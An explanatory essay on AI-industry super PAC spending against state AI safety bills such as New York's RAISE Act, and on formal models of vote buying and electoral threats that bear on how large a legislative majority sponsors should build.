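# Large legislative majorities as protection against AI industry election spending

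## How AI bills, majorities and election money are connected

In 2025 both houses of the New York State Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which places safety duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. On 17 November, before the governor had signed the bill, a political group called Leading the Future named Alex Bores as the first candidate it would oppose in the 2026 elections. Bores, a sponsor of the bill in the State Assembly, was running for Congress. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025) quotes a statement in which the group's leaders said he had pushed "ideological and politically motivated legislation". In *Alex Bores*, an article for *The Nation*, Bores (2026) recalls that the group first pledged "millions" against him and three weeks later put the figure at $10 million or more. He lost the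 Democratic primary in June 2026.

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A primary is an election in which a party's voters choose its candidate, usually with far lower turnout than in the general election. In a safely Democratic district such as Bores's part of Manhattan, the primary more or less decides who goes to Congress.

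Anyone who wants to pass another AI safety bill now has to plan for spending of this kind, and one obvious precaution is to collect more votes. A minimal winning coalition has just enough votes to pass a bill, so losing any one supporter defeats it. An oversized coalition has more votes than the bill needs. The margin is the number of supporters a bill can lose and still pass. Winning extra supporters may require a weaker text, a favour on some other bill, or months of persuasion. Whether rich opponents make this worthwhile depends a good deal on what they are trying to do with their money.

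### What the RAISE Act requires

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in imminent danger. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the law, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

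### Who is spending

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its launch release, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), lists as supporters the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. The group is run by Zac Moffatt, a strategist from Republican campaigns, and Josh Vlasto, a strategist who once worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. Vlasto also works for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future was modeled. The group spends on Democratic races through an arm called Think Big and on Republican races through one called American Mission. It gave each arm $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according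 to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Another offshoot, Build American AI, runs policy advertisements.

By April 2026 the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) found that all $25 million the super PAC raised in the first quarter came from a16z and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The available money may since have shrunk, because *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after pressure from tech workers.

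The group wants one national framework for AI instead of separate state rules. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes its leaders' objection to a "patchwork of regulation". At the launch, they promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China take the lead, as well as politicians who support such policies. They say the framework would create American jobs, win the race against China and protect children, users and communities. Vlasto denies that the group opposes state laws as such. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), he says it supports the final version of the RAISE Act. The group still spent about $8 million against Bores, which CNBC attributes largely to his push for a tougher version.

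Public First, the main rival network, formed some months later in direct response. Its leaders are also a bipartisan pair, the former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah. Its central organisation is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can engage in politics without publishing its donors. Three super PACs are affiliated with it: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. At the end of June 2026 the organisation said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Public First PAC took in about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from executives and employees of the AI company Anthropic, including $1 million from its chief executive,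 Dario Amodei. Staff at Google and OpenAI also gave.

Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, in two equal gifts in February and July 2026. In the July announcement, Anthropic (2026) states that both gifts are for public education and policy work only and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Anthropic's February announcement (2026) mentions public education but not this restriction, and Bloomberg Government reported the gift under the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Even if the restriction has been in place from the start, it applies only to Anthropic's money. If Anthropic pays for the education work, Public First Action can spend other donors' money on elections, and it sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter. Because the nonprofit does not have to name its donors, outsiders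 cannot easily check whose money that was.

Anthropic lists Public First's priorities as transparency from the leading AI companies, a robust federal framework, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Public First opposes preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards first. Carson told CNBC that with a comprehensive federal approach preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". So both networks say they would accept a single federal law. Their disagreement is narrower than their advertising suggests, and is about how much that law must contain before it overrides state laws.

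Other groups are smaller or more specialised. Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC that Democratic organisers founded with the support of tech workers. It campaigns for strong AI safety rules and workers' rights, and against what it regards as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. It held under $400,000 at the end of June. In October it announced $1.2 million of spending against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed, two Republicans and a Democrat. Innovation Council Action, backed by the White House adviser David Sacks, plans to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and spend accordingly. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has its own committees for state-level contests, including one in California with $20 million and another called the American Technology Excellence Project with $45 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour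 $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Meta's focus on state contests matters because the safety laws passed so far have come from state legislatures.

### From sponsorship to the next election

A bill starts with a sponsor, whom opponents can then publicly link to it. This is also the easiest stage at which to stop a bill, because a legislator who expects opposition can decline to introduce it without a recorded vote.

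The bill then goes through committees and a floor vote. Opponents can hire lobbyists, run advertisements, or threaten to spend against members at the next election. The RAISE Act's sponsors say in their own press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), that tech lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. It still passed by a wide margin.

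The spare votes counted for much less once the bill reached Governor Kathy Hochul. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations by proposing to replace the whole text with something close to SB 53, a weaker California law. The legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the new oversight office. They lost the ban on releasing unsafe models, which MultiState had highlighted, and a test that would have used computing cost instead of revenue to decide which companies the law covers. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would pass the agreed rewrite, which she signed in March 2026.

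The governor's stated objection was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). We can only guess whether the prospect of industry money in her re-election year also influenced her. A two-thirds vote in each house can override a New York veto, so a big enough coalition has some leverage over a governor in principle, but legislators seldom override a veto by a governor from their own party.

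The election comes last, so Leading the Future's advertisements against Bores reached voters after the floor vote and could not undo it. The group was also not trying to remove him from the Assembly, since he was leaving it to run for Congress. The sponsor of a state bill can be fairly safe in his legislative seat but become vulnerable to election spending when he runs for higher office.

### Winning votes, punishing supporters, discouraging the rest

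Opponents of an AI bill can spend money to win votes before the roll call, to punish supporters after it, or to discourage other legislators from supporting the next bill. The protection a large margin offers is different in each case.

If a bill has $n$ supporters and needs $q$ votes, its margin is $n - q$, and an opponent trying to defeat it in a vote must persuade $n - q + 1$ of them to stop supporting it. In a chamber of 150 where passage needs 76 votes regardless of attendance, a bill with 80 supporters has a margin of 4, so the opponent must persuade 5. With 110 supporters, the margin is 34 and the opponent must persuade 35. That need not cost seven times as much, because the last thirty members to sign on may care least about the bill and be the cheapest to persuade. A margin also doesn't protect a bill that never gets a vote, and a committee chair or speaker can keep it off the floor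 however many members support it.

Once a bill has passed, a large majority can protect its supporters from punishment only by giving an opponent more legislators to choose from. If the opponent can afford campaigns against five legislators and picks them at random, each of 76 supporters has about a 6.6 percent chance of being targeted, and each of 110 has about a 4.5 percent chance. But opponents don't pick at random. Leading the Future targeted a sponsor who was running for an open seat, and thirty more votes for the bill would have done very little to protect him.

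Deterrence is harder to establish because its effects fall on other people and on later bills. Bores says that Leading the Future's founders spoke publicly of wanting to "make an example" of him, and he predicted that his defeat would send a chill through every statehouse. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Bloomberg that members of both parties were scared of a repeat of Fairshake's campaign. Neither man is neutral, since Bores had an obvious interest in presenting his race that way and Calidas's group favors tougher AI rules. The spending also has a simpler explanation. Congress may soon write the national framework that Leading the Future wants, so the group had good reason to keep a capable opponent out of Congress, whatever lesson anyone else drew. One campaign can serve all of these purposes at once, so the spending alone does not reveal its purpose.

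If deterrence does work, a large majority offers less protection than its size suggests. Members who joined a popular bill because support seemed politically safe may all reconsider at once after reading about the same primary. An opponent could pay for a campaign against one of those 35 members and hope it scares the other 34, instead of having to win over each one separately.

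## Models of vote buying: when a larger majority is cheaper to hold

The classic argument for stopping at a bare majority comes from the political scientist William Riker. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), he treated politics as a contest over a fixed prize that the winners divide. A member beyond the number needed to win takes a share and contributes nothing, so rational players who can count the votes form minimal winning coalitions, a result known as the size principle. Riker accepted that a leader unsure of the count will collect some spare votes, but this uncertainty justifies a margin only about as large as the likely counting error.

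A safety law isn't quite a fixed prize, since one more legislator's vote for it doesn't reduce anyone's protection. But the concessions that sponsors make to win votes do weaken the law. By Riker's reasoning, a sponsor who already has 76 votes in a chamber of 150 gains nothing by weakening the text to reach 110.

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) notes that virtually every earlier formal model of vote buying had predicted or assumed minimal winning coalitions, which are just large enough to win. The argument for such a coalition leaves out an opponent who watches it form and then tries to break it. Groseclose and Snyder added this opponent and found that a larger coalition is often cheaper to hold.

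### The basic calculation

In the model, side A wants a bill to pass and side B wants to keep the existing law. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, set out the steps:

1. A offers each legislator some amount, possibly nothing, for a vote in favor.
2. B sees A's offers and makes its own offers for votes against.
3. Each legislator adds A's offer to his or her own leaning toward the bill and votes yes if the total exceeds B's offer. Each side pays only the legislators who vote as it asked.

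Both sides know the legislators' leanings, and A knows $W$, the most that B would pay to defeat the bill. B will attack if it can break the coalition for less than $W$, so A has to make the cheapest successful attack cost at least $W$. If A can't afford that, it offers nothing, because B would defeat the bill anyway.

Suppose the legislators don't care either way about the bill. It needs $k$ votes and A builds a coalition of $m$. To defeat it, B must win back $m-k+1$ members, and will choose the cheapest ones. A therefore does best to make every member equally expensive, since any extra paid to one member is wasted if B can go around him. Each member has to cost B at least $W/(m-k+1)$, and A pays that amount $m$ times:

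$$C(m) = \frac{mW}{m-k+1}$$

For a chamber of 101 members where 51 votes pass a bill, the formula gives these costs:

| Coalition | Members B must win back | A's offer to each | A's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | $W$ | $51W$ |
| 61 | 11 | about $0.09W$ | about $5.5W$ |
| 76 | 26 | about $0.04W$ | about $2.9W$ |
| 101 | 51 | about $0.02W$ | about $2.0W$ |

With exactly 51 supporters, B can spend its whole budget on any one of them, so A has to protect each against an offer of $W$, at a total cost of $51W$. A 52nd member forces B to split the money between two targets, which halves the offer to each and cuts A's total cost to $26W$. Later additions save less. Going from 76 members to all 101 saves a little under $W$.

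The formula can also be written as $W + (k-1)W/(m-k+1)$, so the total is more than $W$ for a coalition of any size. Even if every member joins, A needs nearly twice what B is willing to spend. Advocates of AI safety laws who have less money than their opponents, and nothing else to offer, therefore can't hold a majority in a chamber of indifferent legislators.

### Reluctant members and committed ones

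Some legislators dislike the bill, and A has to overcome that dislike before its offer protects anything. Let $W$ be 10, let the first 60 members be indifferent, and let each member beyond the 60th need an extra 0.5. For $m$ of 60 or more, A's cost is then

$$C(m) = \frac{10m}{m-50} + 0.5(m-60)$$

A coalition of 60 members costs 60, one of 70 costs 40, and the cheapest, with 82, costs about 36.6. Recruiting all 101 would cost about 40.3. So A should leave 19 members out, but it doesn't need to hit that number exactly, because any coalition of 70 to 101 costs within about 10 percent of the minimum. Stopping at 60 costs over 60 percent more than the minimum.

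The best coalition size depends on how much B would pay and how much extra reluctant members need. If B would pay only 5, the cheapest coalition has 72 members, and if B would pay 30, A should recruit everyone. If each reluctant member needs an extra 5 instead of 0.5, A should stop at 60. The general prediction, as Fehrler and Schneider put it, is that the majority grows with B's willingness to pay and shrinks as legislators lean more toward the status quo. A rich opponent is therefore a reason to build a larger coalition, if the additional members aren't too hostile.

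Advocates with little money have more use for legislators who already favor the bill, and enough of these legislators can protect it even if each supports it only mildly. A bill with 51 supporters survives without any payment only if every one of them would turn down 10. With 76 supporters, B has to win over 26, so each needs to turn down only about 0.38. With all 101 in favor, a preference worth 0.2 each is enough, since B would have to spend 10.2 to win over 51 of them.

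B will target the members who are cheapest to buy. If 50 of the 76 would never defect but the other 26 would each do so for 0.1, B can defeat the bill for about 2.6. A published vote count of 76 doesn't show how little B would have to pay those 26. To judge how safe a bill is, a whip should add up what the opponent would have to pay to win back the cheapest $m-k+1$ supporters, and compare that with what the opponent might spend.

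### What advocates can offer

The papers use the term "bribes", but trading money for a vote is a crime in the United States, and advocates mostly give legislators other things. They can amend the bill, share credit for it, or provide political cover, such as an endorsement that helps a member explain the vote at home. They can also help with campaigns within the limits of election law. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, give investment in a legislator's district as an example of a payment.

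Not everything a coalition's leaders can offer members behaves like money. A single exemption for university researchers may satisfy twenty members as easily as one, so a large coalition can take fewer concessions to hold than the formula suggests. Credit has the opposite effect, because being one of eighty sponsors is worth less to a member than being one of three. Riker's point about dividing a prize applies to credit.

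Amendments can also change $W$, B's willingness to pay, which in the model is the difference between what the existing law and the new bill are worth to B. A milder bill therefore attracts a smaller attack. In the example above, lowering $W$ from 10 to 5 reduces the cost of the cheapest coalition from about 36.6 to about 22.4, before counting any votes that the amendment itself brings in. Leading the Future's stated support for the final version of the RAISE Act fits this pattern, although it is debatable how much a public statement reveals about willingness to pay. Sponsors can weaken the text only so far before the bill no longer does what they wanted.

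A legislator may also receive an amendment's benefits without voting for the bill. If the exemption becomes law, the universities in a defector's district get it too. Campaign help is easier to reserve for legislators who kept their word, but it arrives later, so they have to trust that it will come.

### Two chambers and a governor

The formula covers one vote in one chamber, but most state bills must pass two chambers and get the governor's signature. B can stop the bill at any one stage, so A must make blocking it cost at least $W$ at every stage. Suppose each chamber has 101 indifferent members. If A buys every member's vote, it pays about $2W$ per chamber. An indifferent governor counts as a coalition of one with one vote needed, so the formula gives $W$. The total is about $5W$.

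If A has all 101 members in one chamber but only 51 in the other, B attacks the second chamber, and A's margin in the first is useless. A larger legislative majority also doesn't make the governor more expensive to win over unless it is big enough for a credible veto override. *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures* (Myerson and Diermeier, 1999) uses a vote-buying model to study how a second chamber and a presidential veto affect how a legislature organises itself, so the literature treats the chambers and the executive as part of one contest.

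### An error in the original paper

Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, analyzed the model with a finite number of voters and derived the exact conditions under which the cheapest coalition is a bare majority or the entire chamber. He also showed that a bare majority can be cheapest even when a condition that Groseclose and Snyder had stated as necessary does not hold.

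Groseclose and Snyder (2000) accepted Banks's counterexample in their reply, *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*. They said their proposition holds if one also assumes that the winning side doesn't pay every member of its coalition. They call a coalition in which every member is paid "flooded". They also argued that another of Banks's results strengthens their general claim that minimal winning coalitions should be rare.

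In the worked examples above, A pays every member of the coalition, so those coalitions are flooded and the uncorrected proposition wouldn't apply to them. The costs don't depend on that proposition because they were calculated directly. They also suggest that a bare majority would be unusual. With indifferent members, the 52nd vote saves A $25W$, so A should stop at 51 only if bringing in the next member would cost more than that. A bare majority is also enough if all 51 supporters care so much that none would defect for $W$. This is possible for a cause with devoted backers and a poorly funded opponent, but AI safety bills don't currently face that sort of opponent.

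### Who makes the last offer

The result depends heavily on B moving last. If A could respond to B's offers, A would need only a bare majority, and Riker's advice would be right again.

According to Fehrler and Schneider, Groseclose and Snyder give two reasons for their order of moves. The existing law stays in force unless a bill beats it, so people who want change must commit themselves first, and defenders of the existing law can then react. A coalition may also have to survive several sessions, which gives opponents repeated chances to attack it. The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman find this order artificial because nothing prevents both groups from approaching legislators at the same time.

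Which side acts last probably varies from one AI bill to another. A friendly speaker who calls the vote as soon as the count reaches 51 gives advocates almost the last move in that chamber. But the RAISE Act faced a rewrite after both houses had passed it, so a well-timed floor vote would not have secured the bill's final text.

Fehrler and Schneider tested the model in a laboratory. Participants played the two lobbies, seven legislators voted according to fixed rules, and the scenarios varied the lobbies' willingness to pay and the legislators' leanings. As predicted, the participants who moved first bought supermajorities, and most predictions about when majorities would grow or shrink were correct. The exact number and size of the offers often differed from the theory. When both lobbies moved at once, the model predicted behavior less well, although most of the patterns remained.

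They expect this because a weaker lobby tends to concentrate its money on a few legislators, while a stronger one spreads it widely. So a broad coalition can still make sense when the lobbies don't move in a fixed order. The experiment provides no evidence about how real legislators vote, because a fixed rule decided every vote.

### Repeated offers

Real lobbying goes on for months, and either side can raise its offer. In *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2004), two parties take turns making offers, and the bidding ends only when two rounds pass without a change. B is therefore no longer guaranteed the last move, so there is much less reason to buy extra members.

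They analyse two kinds of offer: up-front payments for particular votes, and campaign promises. A promise takes effect only if the party making it wins, and the recipient gets it regardless of their vote, rather like the amendment that benefits a defector's district.

When the parties can use up-front payments and legislators care very little about the result, the party with the larger budget wins and pays almost nothing, because its rival can see that bidding is pointless. Real legislators do care how they vote, because their constituents can see it. Dekel and colleagues solve that case only when both budgets are large. Raising the value one legislator places on a party's position by \$1 then helps the party about as much as adding \$0.50 to its budget, because the party can move money to whichever legislator is wavering.

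In the version with promises only, a margin of existing supporters does help. If 60 of 101 members each favor the bill by an amount worth 1, the opponent must spend 10 to win over ten of them before the two budgets compete on equal terms. The opponent therefore wins only if its budget exceeds the budget of the side backing the bill by at least about 10. With 51 such members, a lead of about 1 is enough.

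If the parties are even slightly unsure of each other's budgets, each one in its turn buys the least expensive majority it can get rather than a still larger coalition, and the money goes to members near the middle. In Snyder's earlier *On Buying Legislatures* (1991), which has no last-minute attack, lobbyists similarly pay the most to legislators who are slightly opposed to a change. Advocates should keep resources in reserve when each side can answer the other's offers. With indifferent members, the winner of the promise game pledges only slightly more than the loser's budget, compared with nearly twice $W$ for the side that has to commit first in Groseclose and Snyder's model. The comparison is rough because the two models define payments differently, but being able to reply is clearly valuable.

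Whether this describes an AI bill depends on how quickly advocates can react. A donor network with cash on hand may react within a week, while a coalition of volunteers negotiating a bill's wording may not react before the session ends.

### Not knowing what the opponent will spend

Uncertainty doesn't always count against a larger majority. In the original model, A sets its offers so that an attack costs exactly $W$, which means A loses if it underestimates $W$ even slightly. Outsiders know roughly what Leading the Future has raised, but they can't know how much of it the group would spend on one bill in one state.

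Guarding against an underestimate of the opponent's spending is much cheaper with a large coalition. With 51 members, A has to spend 51 more to withstand an attack that is larger by 1, because it must spend 1 more on every member. With 61 members the figure is about 5.5, and with 82 it is about 2.6. This gives an advocate who fears having underestimated the opponent a further reason to build a coalition well above a bare majority, at least when the opponent moves last.

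Sponsors may also misjudge the legislators. *Lobbying and Legislative Uncertainty* models lobbying when neither side knows members' positions exactly. Lobbyists on both sides may then be active at once, as they are on AI, whereas in Groseclose and Snyder's equilibrium only one side pays. Lobbyists give more to moderates than to members at the extremes, and they also give more to members whose positions are uncertain to an average degree.

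### When members care whether the bill passes

In Groseclose and Snyder's model, legislators care about how they vote, regardless of whether the bill passes. But many real supporters of a safety bill mainly want it to become law, and a large majority can make them easier to buy off. A member of a 51-vote coalition knows that defecting would kill the bill, while a member of a 76-vote coalition can take the opponent's offer and assume that the others will pass the bill anyway. If 26 members do this, the bill fails.

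*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) describes an extreme case of this problem. Its example has three neighbors voting on a development they all oppose, but the argument works for a group of any size and any voting rule short of unanimity. Suppose that all 101 legislators want an AI bill to pass and each values its passage at \$1,000. An opponent offers each of them a penny to vote no, plus another \$1,000 if that vote turns out to be decisive. A member whose vote isn't decisive is a penny better off voting no. So is a member whose vote is decisive, because the \$1,000 makes up for losing the bill. Everyone therefore votes no, and because no single vote is decisive, the opponent defeats a bill that every legislator wanted for only \$1.01.

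None of this depends on how many supporters the bill started with, so a margin gives no protection in this model. Dal Bó shows that the same kind of outside influence can produce a majority with one vote to spare, a supermajority of any size, or a unanimous vote, so the size of a majority is weak evidence about how it formed.

His result requires rather special conditions, and he relaxes them in turn. If the opponent can pay only for the vote itself, without a bonus for decisive ones, it must compensate 51 members in full, which costs about \$51,000. If members also lose something with constituents when they are seen to vote no, say the equivalent of \$300 each, the opponent must cover that loss too. Its cheapest approach is then to offer 52 members \$300 each, plus the bonus for a decisive vote. Since 51 no votes are enough, none of the 52 is decisive, so the opponent never pays the bonus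 and spends about \$15,600. Parties can also help by enforcing agreements among their members.

A second buyer makes free capture impossible in Dal Bó's model, though he adds that it can reappear if entering the contest costs a potential rival even a little. AI bills attract organised money on both sides and usually end in public roll calls, so they differ greatly from the \$1.01 case. An opponent would also have trouble explaining such an offer to a legislator, let alone delivering on it through independent election spending. The milder problem of members who think their own vote doesn't matter is much more plausible.

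Louis-Sidois and Musolff show how the side that wants a bill can exploit the same thinking. Their model has a single buyer, and only each member knows how much he dislikes the proposal. With three members, suppose each would lose something between 0 and 1 if the proposal passed, and two votes are needed. If the buyer approaches two of them, each is decisive whenever the other agrees, so she must offer each the maximum of 1 and pay 2 in total. If she approaches all three, a member's vote matters only when exactly one of the others votes yes. When the others agree only if their loss is below $v$, the chance of that is $2v(1-v)$, so a member whose own loss is $v$ has an expected loss of $2v^2(1-v)$ from voting yes. This is never more than 8/27, or about 0.30, so an offer slightly above that wins all three for a total of about 0.89.

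In Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model, the cheapest plan always includes offers to roughly 50 percent more members than the vote requires, or to everyone if the chamber is too small. With 51 votes needed out of 101, that means at least 76 offers, even though no opponent is attacking. The offers have to be public, however. An earlier version of the work, *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (2019), showed that the saving disappears if members know only their own offers, because they then suspect that the buyer has approached just enough people and that their votes are decisive. A public list of cosponsors would presumably make the offers of support for an AI bill easier to believe. Louis-Sidois and Musolff also predict that party leaders can easily keep their members in line when everyone expects a large margin.

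But a coalition put together this cheaply is poorly defended. If an opponent appeared in the three-member example, it would need to win back two members who had each accepted about 0.30, so 0.60 would be enough. Against the bare majority, it might have had to offer a single member as much as 1. Thirty votes gained because the bill looks certain to pass are therefore worth much less to advocates than thirty votes from legislators whose own constituents want the law.

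## Models of threats: how punishing one legislator can move many

In the vote-buying models, an opponent that wants 35 legislators to change sides has to pay all 35. With election spending, the opponent can instead threaten to spend against legislators who support the bill, and it then pays nothing for those who give in. With $10 million, it could offer each of the 35 about $286,000, or it could warn each of them that it has $10 million to spend on defeating them. Adding supporters reduces how much the opponent can offer each legislator, but doing so weakens the threat only if enough of them defy it together, since the opponent can't spend the same $10 million in 35 districts.

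### Threats that leave no trace in the accounts

*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models an interest group that cares about one policy but not about who wins the election. Voters respond partly to the difference between the two candidates' campaign spending. In most earlier models, a group's contribution to a candidate depended only on that candidate's position. In this model, it can also depend on the rival's position, so the group can tell a candidate that it will fund her opponent unless she supports its policy.

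Suppose the group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 and would have given her opponent $10,000 if she had refused. She then supports the policy as strongly as if she had received a $12,000 gift with no threat. The group can also threaten the weaker candidate by offering to raise its gift to his rival from $2,000 to $10,000, so he supports the policy as if he had received the $8,000 difference. Public records would show only the $2,000, the tip of the iceberg in the paper's title.

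Chamon and Kaplan apply this to the US sugar program, which was worth about $1 billion to the industry in 1998. The industry contributed only $2.8 million in that two-year election cycle. It had 17 political action committees, which give directly to candidates within legal limits. Eleven of them had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most that each could give one candidate. Together those 11 could have given $110,000 to the opponent of any House winner. Across 435 seats that comes to $48 million, or 40 times what the committees actually gave in House races.

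But the $48 million counts the same money many times over. The 17 committees together held about $800,000 in reserve, enough to carry out seven of the 435 threats. The small reserve hardly matters if almost every member gives in. But if fifty members had defied the industry at once, most of them would have escaped punishment. A large coalition can help against threats only because an opponent can threaten far more people than it can punish.

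The evidence for the iceberg model is indirect. In House elections from 1984 to 1990, committees that gave to both parties rarely gave to both candidates in the same race, as the model predicts. Even in the closest races, only about 7 percent of their money was "redundant" in this sense. They also gave more to safe winners than to candidates in close contests. But a donor who only wanted access to future officeholders would behave much the same way. As evidence of actual threats, Chamon and Kaplan offer anecdotes, such as the tobacco industry's shift toward Republicans in the 1990s after Democrats supported laws and lawsuits against it.

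Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, describe a less sinister explanation for small contributions, which is that donors gain little leverage because a single contribution has no firm link to a candidate's election prospects or a legislator's decisions. Both explanations predict small contributions, so the amounts alone can't show which is right.

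The *Citizens United* decision of 2010 and a related ruling removed the limits on independent spending, which made much larger threats possible. Chamon and Kaplan predicted that interest groups would gain influence as a result, but that the biggest might spend less because threats alone could get them what they wanted. Leading the Future nevertheless spent about $8 million against Alex Bores. The group wanted to keep him out of Congress, but it may also have needed to show that it would carry out its threats, which the iceberg model doesn't account for.

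### Why anyone would believe a costly threat

Pressure groups can punish even an official who refuses bribes. In *Capture by Threat*, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003) model a policy maker who wants to be reelected and would therefore choose good policies in every situation if pressure groups couldn't harass him. When they can, he chooses good policies only in some situations. Honest and able leaders may therefore adopt bad policies, and needed reforms may come late. The public has reason to make harassment harder, to make office more rewarding, and to elect "strong" leaders. Dal Bó and Di Tella also suggest that political parties may exist to protect against such pressure.

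Groups can combine threats with bribes. In *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006), an official who would lose $c$ by doing the group a favor accepts a bribe $b$ if $b \ge c - p$, where $p$ is what he would lose if punished for refusing. If he would lose 10 by doing the favor and 6 by being punished, a bribe of 4 is enough. Whether he accepts or refuses, he ends up 6 worse off than if the group had left him alone. This makes able people less willing to take public office, so threats can reduce the supply of future bill sponsors without changing any sitting legislator's vote.

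Both models assume that officials believe the threat. Officials have some reason to doubt it, because punishing an official who has refused costs money and doesn't undo the refusal. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) explains why a group might punish anyway. In its model, a group faces several officials in turn, and each can see how it treated the earlier ones. Some groups always punish refusals, and officials aren't sure whether they are dealing with one of those. A group that would rather save its money may therefore punish an early refusal so that later officials will think it always punishes.

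In one illustration, ten officials would each lose 3 by doing the favor. The group can make an official lose 1.3, but loses 1 itself by doing so. It would certainly punish any refusal by the first six officials, so each of them accepts a payment of 1.7 instead of 3. After that, the threat weakens and the payments rise because the group has fewer officials left to impress. The group would gain nothing by punishing the last official, unless it really is the tough kind.

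For AI bills, this suggests that an industry has more reason to punish a sponsor while many other states are still considering laws than when it expects only one more vote. In the model, some officials refuse every offer, and the group punishes them anyway for the sake of its reputation with the others. So a targeted legislator standing firm is weak evidence that the threat failed.

### Targets chosen at random

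Now suppose that $m$ legislators support a bill and the opponent has enough money to punish $T$ of them. Punishment costs a legislator $L$, and supporting the bill is worth $b$ to him whether or not it passes, perhaps because his constituents like it. If the opponent picks its targets at random, each supporter expects to lose $(T/m)L$, and support holds when

$$b > \frac{T}{m}L$$

Suppose a legislator values his seat at 100. A campaign that raises his chance of losing it by 10 percentage points then gives him an expected loss of 10. If the bill is worth 0.5 to him, he would accept up to 0.5 percentage points of extra risk of defeat to support it. With $T=2$, $L=10$ and $b=0.5$, the two sides of the inequality are equal at 40 supporters. A coalition of 60 holds because each member expects to lose only about 0.33. In a coalition of 30, each expects to lose about 0.67, so members want to leave,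 and each departure raises the expected loss for those who stay.

The threshold of 40 supporters doesn't depend on how many votes the bill needs. In a 150-seat chamber where 76 votes pass a bill, even a minimal winning coalition is well above the threshold, so further supporters add unneeded protection against random targeting. A 40-seat state senate would reach the threshold only with unanimous support. Advocates who worry about random targeting should compare the total number of supporters, rather than the margin, with $TL/b$.

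When members who care little about a bill withdraw their support, they can cause members who care more to leave too. Suppose a coalition has 50 supporters, of whom 35 value the bill at 0.5 and 15 value it at 0.35. At first, each expects to lose 0.4 by supporting it. The 15 leave, which raises the expected loss for the remaining 35 to about 0.57, so they leave too. Ten more members who valued the bill at 0.5 would have kept the coalition together by lowering the initial expected loss to 0.33.

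A coalition well above the threshold can still collapse. If each of the 60 supporters expects the other 59 to stay, it makes sense to stay. But if each expects nearly everyone to leave, it makes sense to leave, because anyone who stays is almost certain to be punished. Whichever expectation they share can come true because they act on it.

### Targets in an announced order

The opponent can remove that uncertainty by publishing a list of legislators and announcing that it will punish the first two who still support the bill. Those two now compare a certain loss of 10 with a benefit of 0.5, and they withdraw. The third and fourth legislators are then first in line and face the same choice. If everyone can follow this reasoning, all 60 supporters withdraw, and the opponent needs enough money for only one campaign but never has to spend it. The same would happen with 600 supporters.

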